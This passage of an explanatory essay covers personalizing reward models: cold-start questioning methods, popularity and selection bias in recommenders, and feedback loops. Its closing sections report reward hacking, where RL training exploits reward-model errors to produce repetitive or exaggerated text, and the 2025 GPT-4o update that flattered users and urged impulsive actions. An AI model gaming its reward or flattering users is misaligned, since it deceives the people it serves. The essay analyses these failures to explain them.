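Suppose a newcomer gives four answers, each with an 80% chance under Gwen's scores and a 50% chance under Hugo's. With κ = 1, Gwen's weight is (0.8/0.5)⁴ ≈ 6.6 times Hugo's, so the newcomer's embedding is 87% Gwen's and 13% Hugo's. After eight such answers, it is 98% Gwen's. This weighting follows Bayes' rule, assuming the newcomer is a copy of one of the neighbors and each was equally likely beforehand.

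The test used 100 simulated newcomers, 25 from each of four groups, and each newcomer judged 16 pairs. Accuracy on new pairs was 61.6%, compared with 59.9% for a plain average of the same neighbors, 59.2% for an embedding optimized on the newcomer's answers, and 55.7% for the pooled model. Even the plain average did fairly well, probably because people who share a choice are more likely to belong to the same group.

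This doesn't show that averaging beats fitting in general, because a CoPL embedding has 512 numbers, far too many to fit from 16 answers, while PReF fits about six. Unlike fitting, averaging can only place new users among existing ones. A new user whose tastes are more extreme than everyone else's will therefore be represented as more moderate than they are.

CoPL also needs new users to judge responses that others have judged, which a service can arrange by giving them pairs from an existing survey. In the four-group simulation, a new user who judges 16 survey pairs has judged a pair in common with about a hundred of the 10,000 earlier users.

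### Choosing the questions

Recommenders can also learn about newcomers by interviewing them. In the earlier example of five films, the item embeddings were (1, 0) for the heist thriller, (−1, 0) for the family drama and (0, 1) for the slapstick comedy. A newcomer's rating of the thriller reveals the first number in their embedding, which is enough to predict their rating of the drama. Asking about the comedy next is more useful than asking about the drama because it reveals the second number.

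A good question must also be one that people can answer. Suppose 80% of newcomers have seen a film that 95% of viewers like, and 30% have seen one that half of viewers like. An answer about the divisive film gives 1 bit of information, as does any yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, while an answer about the popular film gives 0.29 bits. Because some newcomers haven't seen each film, asking about the popular one gives an average of 0.23 bits and asking about the divisive one gives 0.30, so the divisive film is only slightly better. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, by Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), cites several recommender methods for choosing questions. One of them, by Golbandi, Koren and Lempel (2011), uses decision trees, in which each answer determines the next question.

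PReF chooses pairs of responses by how uncertain their score difference is. After each answer, it computes the matrix

H = βI + Σ P(1 − P) φφᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, P is the predicted probability of the choice, φ is the difference between the two responses' basis values, and the sum runs over the answers so far. The uncertainty of a new pair is proportional to √(φᵀH⁻¹φ). The factor P(1 − P) measures how much each answer contributes. It is 0.25 when either choice was equally likely and 0.02 when the model was 98% sure, so predictable answers count for little.

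For the new user who chose the formal answer, H is 1 in the direction of accuracy and 1.77 in the direction of formality. The uncertainty is 2.0 for a pair that differs by 2 in accuracy and 1.5 for a pair that differs by 2 in formality, so PReF would select the pair that differs in accuracy next.

In a test with simulated users by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 answers to these questions gave the same performance as more than 40 answers to random questions. They did not test a fixed list of good questions, which would take less computation and might achieve much of the same reduction in answers.

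### Asking about qualities directly

In CAPE, the method of Bose, Li and colleagues, new users rate how much they want a given quality, such as humor or formal definitions, from 1 to 5. Before any new users arrive, CAPE learns from complete preference profiles how these preferences correlate. Someone who rejects a conversational tone, for example, is more likely to want formal definitions. CAPE then predicts a new user's preferences for all the qualities, including those the user was not asked to rate.

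One way CAPE picks questions is by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the person's embedding. This is different from asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Suppose there are two equally common types of people. For one question, 90% of the first type say yes and 90% of the second say no. For another, both types are equally likely to say yes or no. Both answers are equally hard to predict, but the first question gives 0.53 bits about the person's type and the second gives none.

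The experiments used simulated users with medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. For each question, a response could have 15 qualities, and the average user cared about two to four of them. After five answers, a language model wrote a response based on the predicted profile, and another call to the same model judged how well it suited the user. A score of 0 means the response was no better than a generic one, and 100 means it was as good as one written from the user's full profile.

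| Subject | Average profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

Bose, Li and colleagues emphasize their method's lead over reinforcement learning, 80.8 to 68.5. The reinforcement learning approach trained a language model to ask questions by giving it a single reward at the end of each conversation. There are 360,360 ways to ask five of 15 questions in order, and the final reward doesn't show which question helped. The model ended up asking everybody much the same questions, and in mathematics it never changed the next question in response to an answer.

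But the average profile, which requires no questions, beat reinforcement learning in three of the four subjects. CAPE's five questions improved on the average profile by about 5 points. As with film ratings, most of the improvement came from what people have in common.

Those 5 points depend on the learned correlations. Without them, the program learns from each answer only about the quality in question. For a user who cares about three of 15 qualities, five random questions will miss all three 26% of the time. In the experiments, removing the correlations left performance near that of the average profile, no matter how many questions the program asked.

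Choosing questions adaptively mattered less. With the correlations in place, five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap and five random ones closed 21%, so adaptive selection saved about one question per user. It saved many more in PReF, perhaps because a random pair of responses may hardly differ in anything the new user cares about, whereas each of CAPE's questions isolates one quality.

The simulated users had fixed preferences and could report them when asked. Bose, Li and colleagues kept them from volunteering anything more because, when the users could elaborate on their answers, the reinforcement-learning model started inventing earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

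### Interviewing people about texts

Interviewing new users about texts has one clear advantage over interviewing them about films. A language model can write a question that distinguishes two tastes, and the user can read it immediately. A film recommender is limited to existing films that the user has seen, which may not include one that distinguishes those tastes.

The most informative φ of a given length points in the direction ν in which H is smallest, an eigenvector of H. PReF steers a language model toward one response with basis values ½ν and another with −½ν. For the newcomer in the example, these would be two equally formal answers, one more accurate than the other.

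The example also has a drawback, because the system would deliberately give a real user one less accurate answer in order to learn something. The two answers must also differ only in the intended way. If the more formal answer is also clearer, the newcomer may choose it for its clarity, and the model will record that as a preference for formality.

Comparing responses also takes longer than rating films, because people can rate a film they have already seen in seconds but have to read both responses in a pair. If each response has 200 words, 15 pairs come to 6,000 words, which takes 25 minutes to read at 240 words per minute, and 40 pairs would take more than an hour. The time PReF saves is therefore valuable, but even 15 pairs is a lot to ask of someone who came with a question of their own. A service could spread the comparisons out by occasionally showing two drafts in reply to the user's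 own prompts. PReF allows this because it takes the prompt first and then looks for a pair of responses.

Direct questions like CAPE's take far less time, but people have to know what they want. Barreto and colleagues argue that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one response to another, which is a reason to learn from their choices. Language models also don't reliably choose good questions. Bose, Li and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a response that suited the user worse than a generic one.

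The answers may also apply only to the subject of the interview. Someone may want a rigorous derivation in mathematics and an intuitive explanation in biology. For this reason, Bose, Li and colleagues treat every new task as a cold start, even for people with a long history, and CAPE has the user answer five questions each time. PReF and LoRe rely on a single interview for all subjects, and 15 answers about recipes may not help much in predicting how the same person wants a tax question answered.

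## Popularity bias and feedback loops in deployed recommenders

After a new user's first few answers, a deployed recommender learns mainly from how people respond to the items it selects for them, which are not a random sample of the catalogue. Studies of film, book and music recommenders found that this selection favors items that are already popular and serves people with unusual tastes worst.

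### How popular items gain an advantage

The bias starts with the item offset, which raises a well-liked film's predicted rating for everyone. Regularization adds to the bias by shrinking the offsets of films with few ratings. With Koren and Bell's penalty of 25 for film offsets, the model multiplies a film's average difference from the overall mean rating by n / (n + 25), where n is the film's number of ratings. Suppose five people rate a little-known documentary 1 star above the mean, and 5,000 people rate a thriller 0.5 stars above it. The documentary's estimated offset is 0.17 and the thriller's is 0.50, so the model ranks the thriller higher.

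This caution is reasonable, since the five may all be friends of the director. But the penalty on item embeddings also keeps the documentary's embedding close to zero, so the model can't predict which other viewers would like it. The model recommends the thriller instead, which then collects more ratings, while the documentary still has only five.

Researchers measure popularity bias by comparing the popularity of a person's past choices with that of their recommendations. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019) divided users into niche, diverse and blockbuster-focused groups. Every algorithm it tested recommended almost only popular items to people with less interest in them. In *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), a nearest-neighbor method that compares items drew 100% of its recommendations from the most popular category of films,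 even for the most niche-oriented users. A list of the most popular films, which ignores the user's tastes, had the same share.

Book recommenders show the same pattern. For about 83% of the readers in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), at least 20% of the books they had read were unpopular. Readers with the longest histories, who supply the most data, had diverse tastes and read many unpopular books. Most algorithms still recommended mainly popular books to readers with niche or diverse tastes, and these readers received less accurate recommendations.

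Recommending a larger share of popular items than a user's history contains is not always a mistake. If a reader has an 80% chance of enjoying each of ten bestsellers and a 70% chance of enjoying the best obscure book, the ten bestsellers are the better list, even if a third of the books in the reader's history are obscure. The lower accuracy for niche readers is therefore stronger evidence of harm than the mismatch in popularity. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) points out that algorithms differ in how much they amplify popularity, and that each round of recommendations adds to the advantage of popular items.

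### Ratings that people choose to give

The Netflix Prize tested predictions only on ratings customers had chosen to give. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured how much such ratings differ from a random sample. In August and September 2006, they asked users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with the ones the same people had entered while listening. Most of the analysis covers 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten of the songs.

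Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. The difference came from which songs had ratings at all, not from people becoming harsher judges. About 1,700 ratings were for songs that the same person had rated earlier, and the two ratings agreed well.

Marlin and colleagues then estimated how likely a person was to have rated a song, given the number of stars they would give it. For five stars, for example, they divided the share of all user-song pairs that had a recorded five-star rating by the share of random songs that got five stars. The last column of the table is 1 divided by the result.

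| Stars | Chance that a rating exists | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 71 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 91 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 37 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 16 |
| 5 | 22.5% | 4.4 |

On LaunchCast, a listener's favorite songs were 16 times as likely to have a rating as the songs they hated. In a survey, 64.85% of users said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. But 94% said they very often rate songs they love and 78% said the same of songs they hate, a gap far too small to explain a factor of 16. Most of the selection probably happened before users decided whether to rate a song, because LaunchCast used their ratings to choose what to play, so they seldom heard songs they would hate.

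The weights in the table correct for this selection. Suppose we want a model's average error over all N users and M items, but the rating of item i by user u exists only with probability Pᵤᵢ. If ℓᵤᵢ is the error on that rating, we can compute

(1/NM) Σ ℓᵤᵢ / Pᵤᵢ,

where the sum runs over the existing ratings only. Each cell of the table enters the sum with probability Pᵤᵢ and then counts 1/Pᵤᵢ times, so on average it contributes exactly ℓᵤᵢ. Minimizing this sum instead of the ordinary one trains a model for the whole table.

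Suppose people would give one star to 1,000 songs and five stars to another 1,000. At the rates in the table, we would see about 14 one-star ratings and 225 five-star ratings, with an average of 4.8 stars. After weighting, each group counts as 1,000 songs and the average is 3, which is correct. But weighting also amplifies noise. By chance, there could easily be 10 or 18 one-star ratings instead of 14, and the weighted count would then be 714 or 1,286. Weighting cannot correct for ratings that have no chance of existing, because there are none to weight.

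Marlin and colleagues used the same probabilities in a model that sorts users into types and treats a missing rating as weak evidence of dislike. A song that a user would give one star goes unrated 98.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a five-star song, so each missing rating multiplies the odds that the user would give one star rather than five by 1.27.

This model was trained on about 218,000 ratings of songs that users chose themselves and tested on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. Its average error was 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for a model that ignored selection. The model that ignored selection did best with only one type of user, and adding types made its predictions slightly worse.

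Part of this gain probably comes from predicting lower ratings across the board, which helps predict stars but would not change how a recommender ranks songs. The correction also depended on having ratings of randomly chosen songs. When the model had to learn the selection probabilities along with people's tastes, it treated almost all the missing ratings as two stars, and its error stayed well above 0.71. A few thousand random-song ratings from 400 other people were enough to estimate the probabilities.

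### Simulations of feedback loops

If a recommender's choices determine which data it receives, retraining it on those data can compound its errors. This is hard to measure in a real service because nobody knows what customers would have chosen without recommendations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) therefore simulated communities of 100 people whose true preferences they knew.

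In each round, ten new items appear and each person picks one item they haven't picked before. People can judge about 98% of an item's benefit to them in advance, but they pay more attention to the top of the list. They choose the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × (the benefit they expect),

where n is the item's position. An item in tenth place has to promise more than six times the benefit of the first to be chosen over it.

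Chaney and colleagues compared four recommenders with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on people's true preferences. The four used popularity, item attributes, friends' choices, and matrix factorization. They measured how similar two people's behavior was by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who each chose 50 items, with 10 in common, would score 10/90, or about 0.11.

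When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained every round on all the choices so far, all except the random recommender made people's choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have. This extra similarity grew with each round and brought people no benefit. People who benefited less than they would have from ideal recommendations generally also made choices closer to those of their nearest neighbor.

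The popularity recommender increased similarity between randomly paired people the most, and the attribute-based recommender increased it the least. Matrix factorization also concentrated choices on fewer items than the attribute-based recommender did. This is mildly encouraging for per-user reward models, which compute item embeddings from the text, as a content-based recommender would.

These results depend on how the simulated users behave, especially on how strongly they favor the top of the list, although Chaney and colleagues report that the results held for other position effects. The simulation also keeps preferences fixed, so it cannot show whether recommendations change what people like.

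Feedback loops also distort comparisons between methods. If an old recommender decided what people saw, held-out data from that period favor new methods that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, whose website recommends films by collaborative filtering, so its published ratings probably favor collaborative filtering. In a preliminary test, they found that weighting the data could both increase people's benefit and reduce the excess similarity. They advise services to at least record their recommendations along with what people chose.

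### What Netflix deployed

*Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) is Netflix's own account of how the contest's methods fared in a working service. Netflix examined matrix factorization (RMSE 0.8914) and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network (RMSE 0.8990), which were the two most accurate methods in the blend that won the 2007 Progress Prize. A simple combination of the two reached about 0.88. Netflix engineers had to adapt the methods to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and customers who kept adding new ones. Both methods were still part of the recommender in 2013.

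Netflix never deployed the final winning blend. Its engineers tested some of the new methods in it and concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of putting them into production. Two models were enough to lower the RMSE from Cinematch's 0.9514 to 0.88, which is about three quarters of the improvement that the winning blend achieved with at least 800 models.

Netflix had also moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, and from predicting ratings to ranking videos that people would play and enjoy. Popularity is the obvious baseline for that task, since the average customer is most likely to watch what most others are watching. Amatriain gives a simple score for user u and video v as a starting point:

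score(u, v) = w₁p(v) + w₂r(u, v) + b,

where p is popularity, r is the predicted rating, and a program learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from past behavior. If w₁ is large, everybody gets nearly the same list. So popularity entered Netflix's ranking by design as well as through the data. Netflix also recorded which videos it had shown, and where on the page, which is the information needed to correct for selection.

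In 2017, Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many customers were used to shopping sites, where stars show the average of everyone's reviews, and did not realize that Netflix used stars to personalize suggestions. Samuelson (2017) reports in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* that when Netflix tested the change with hundreds of thousands of users, they gave three times as many ratings with thumbs as with stars.

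Another reason, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), was that Netflix's vice president of product, Todd Yellin, saw a big disconnect between how people rated videos and what they watched. Netflix gave up detail in each rating to get more ratings. Chatbot developers face a similar choice between asking for careful comparisons and counting clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But collecting three times as many ratings doesn't reduce selection bias if people still choose what to rate.

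### Majority taste without a popularity count

A newly written response has no popularity count, no offset of its own and no earlier readers, so it can't gain an advantage over other responses from having more data. However, widely shared preferences can dominate its score, because they shape the parameters the model uses to score every response.

*CoPL* shows the difference between shared and disputed preferences in a simulation with two groups. The groups preferred different responses in about half the test pairs.

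| Model | Pairs the groups agreed on | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 74.5% | 49.9% |
| VPL | 72.7% | 50.3% |

The pooled model did as well as it could on contested pairs, since either ranking of the two responses is wrong for half the users. VPL receives each user's earlier choices, so it could have done better. Its result means it learned almost nothing about which group a user belonged to.

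No method except the oracle beat the pooled model on the agreed pairs, so CoPL's overall accuracy of 63.8% implies that it got at least about 54% of the contested pairs right. That is a small improvement over guessing on the pairs that personalization is meant to handle.

Because the two groups are the same size, this simulation has no majority. With unequal groups, a pooled model could predict the larger group's preference on every contested pair, and its average accuracy would not show how inaccurate it was for the smaller group. Developers who want to detect the equivalent of popularity bias therefore have to measure accuracy on contested pairs separately for each group.

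Per-user models can also favor the majority, because they have room for only a few basis functions. Suppose one taste changes the scores of 30% of users by 1 point, and an unrelated taste changes the scores of 2% of users by 2 points. Averaged over all users, the squared effect is 0.30 for the first taste and 0.08 for the second. A model with one basis function left would use it for the first taste, because that reduces the squared error more. The 2% would then have no weight that could express the second taste, however many comparisons they make. Chaney and colleagues suspect that recommenders have the same problem with people whose preferences a low-dimensional model captures badly.

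Selection bias in reward modeling differs from selection bias in recommenders because users judge both responses in a comparison, whether they like them or not, but choose their own prompts. Someone who asks only about programming provides no evidence about their taste in poems. Inverse propensity weighting can't correct for this if the probability that they ask about poems is zero. *CoPL* drew each user's pairs at random from a survey, so its results don't show how much users' choice of prompts matters.

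The drafts a system offers also limit which preferences it can observe. If a chatbot learns that a user likes short answers and then always offers two short drafts, the user can never show a preference for a long one. A developer could let the unpersonalized model write one of the drafts in 5% of comparisons and give those comparisons a weight of 20, the inverse of that probability. The weights would be exact because the developer sets the probability. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses bring back the selection bias that Marlin and colleagues measured, since people decide which responses to rate.

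### Writing text to raise the score

A film recommender that overrates a film can at worst show it to too many people, whose ratings then lower the estimate. The film doesn't change during this process, but a language model trained on a reward model's scores can change its text until the reward model overrates it.

Some overrating is unavoidable when a system picks the draft with the highest predicted score. Suppose each predicted score is the draft's true benefit plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed across drafts with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts then appears 2.5 points better than an average draft but is really only 1.25 points better, because half the apparent gain is error. Picking from more drafts still helps in this idealized case, because the true benefit of the chosen draft rises too.

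If we choose the best of N drafts, no response can become more than N times as likely as it was before, so very strange responses remain rare. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes how training can concentrate on the responses where the reward model's errors are large and positive, even if the reward model is accurate on average over the recorded comparisons. Typical results are repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers.

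The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between predicted and true reward grows along predictable curves as optimization gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human judgments slows this growth, but each round helps less. The survey also cites a result that a broad class of methods for choosing the best of several drafts will first improve the responses and then worsen them.

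A per-user reward model has an additional weakness because it learns a user's weights from few comparisons between ordinary drafts. Suppose a response with formality f is worth f − f²/4 to Ana, which is highest at f = 2. If every draft she compares has a formality between 0 and 1, she always prefers the more formal one, so a linear score that rises with formality predicts all her choices. But training on that score could produce responses with f = 6, which are worth −3 to her, less than an informal answer with f = 0, which is worth 0. PAL's ideal points can represent such a peak, but these comparisons don't show where it is.

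*Rethinking Personalized Generation* provides fairly reassuring evidence for using a factorized per-user model under mild optimization. Each test, across nine datasets, used a reward model to pick the best of up to 64 drafts, then measured how much of a reference text's wording the chosen draft reproduced in the same order. With 64 drafts, the personalized model was the best selector on all nine datasets, ahead of four general reward models. Results improved with more drafts, though on four datasets they leveled off at 16 to 32.

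The same paper also used the model's per-user scores to steer a single response as the language model wrote it. On a dataset of tweets, steering scored 0.426, compared with 0.412 for choosing among 64 drafts. On news it scored 0.136, below the 0.144 of a single unselected draft. Steering may have exploited errors in the scores there, but the lower result could also come from its different procedure for generating text. Neither test trains a language model against the per-user scores, which would be a harder test.

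Training on user feedback without personalization can lead a model to overuse responses that attract positive reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model learned partly from predicted "Love" reactions, which people often gave to friendly goodbyes. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when this signal had a moderate weight and to 2.8% when it had a large one. Only the version with the large weight began repeating phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The researchers limited the problem by trying different weights.

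### Thumbs and flattery in ChatGPT

A similar signal contributed to a well-known chatbot failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 1 and 1.5. The honest answer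 wins by 2 to 1.75 if thumbs count half as much as the main signal, but loses by 2.5 to 2 if they count equally.

Most of OpenAI's tests before release looked good, but its offline evaluations did not specifically track sycophancy. Its trials with a small number of users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. This resembles the problem Chaney and colleagues describe, in which the test data share the bias of the training data.

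The thumbs signal was only one of several changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy is unclear. The signal was also not personalized. With a per-user reward model, people who dislike flattery might have avoided it, while those who reward agreement might have received more of it than with a pooled model.

Experiments on personalized prompts make the second possibility plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. Adding a long conversation after the profile weakened the effect, and relevant conversation without a profile raised the rate by only 1.7 to 2.6 points. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025),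 stored user profiles also tended to increase agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model is poor at building profiles. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

These experiments changed the user information given to the language model, but not the reward it was trained on. A per-user reward model could directly learn a user's preference for agreement. If one of its basis functions measures how much a response agrees with the user, each thumbs-up for an answer that agrees increases that user's weight on the function. Training would then produce more agreement for the users who gave those ratings.
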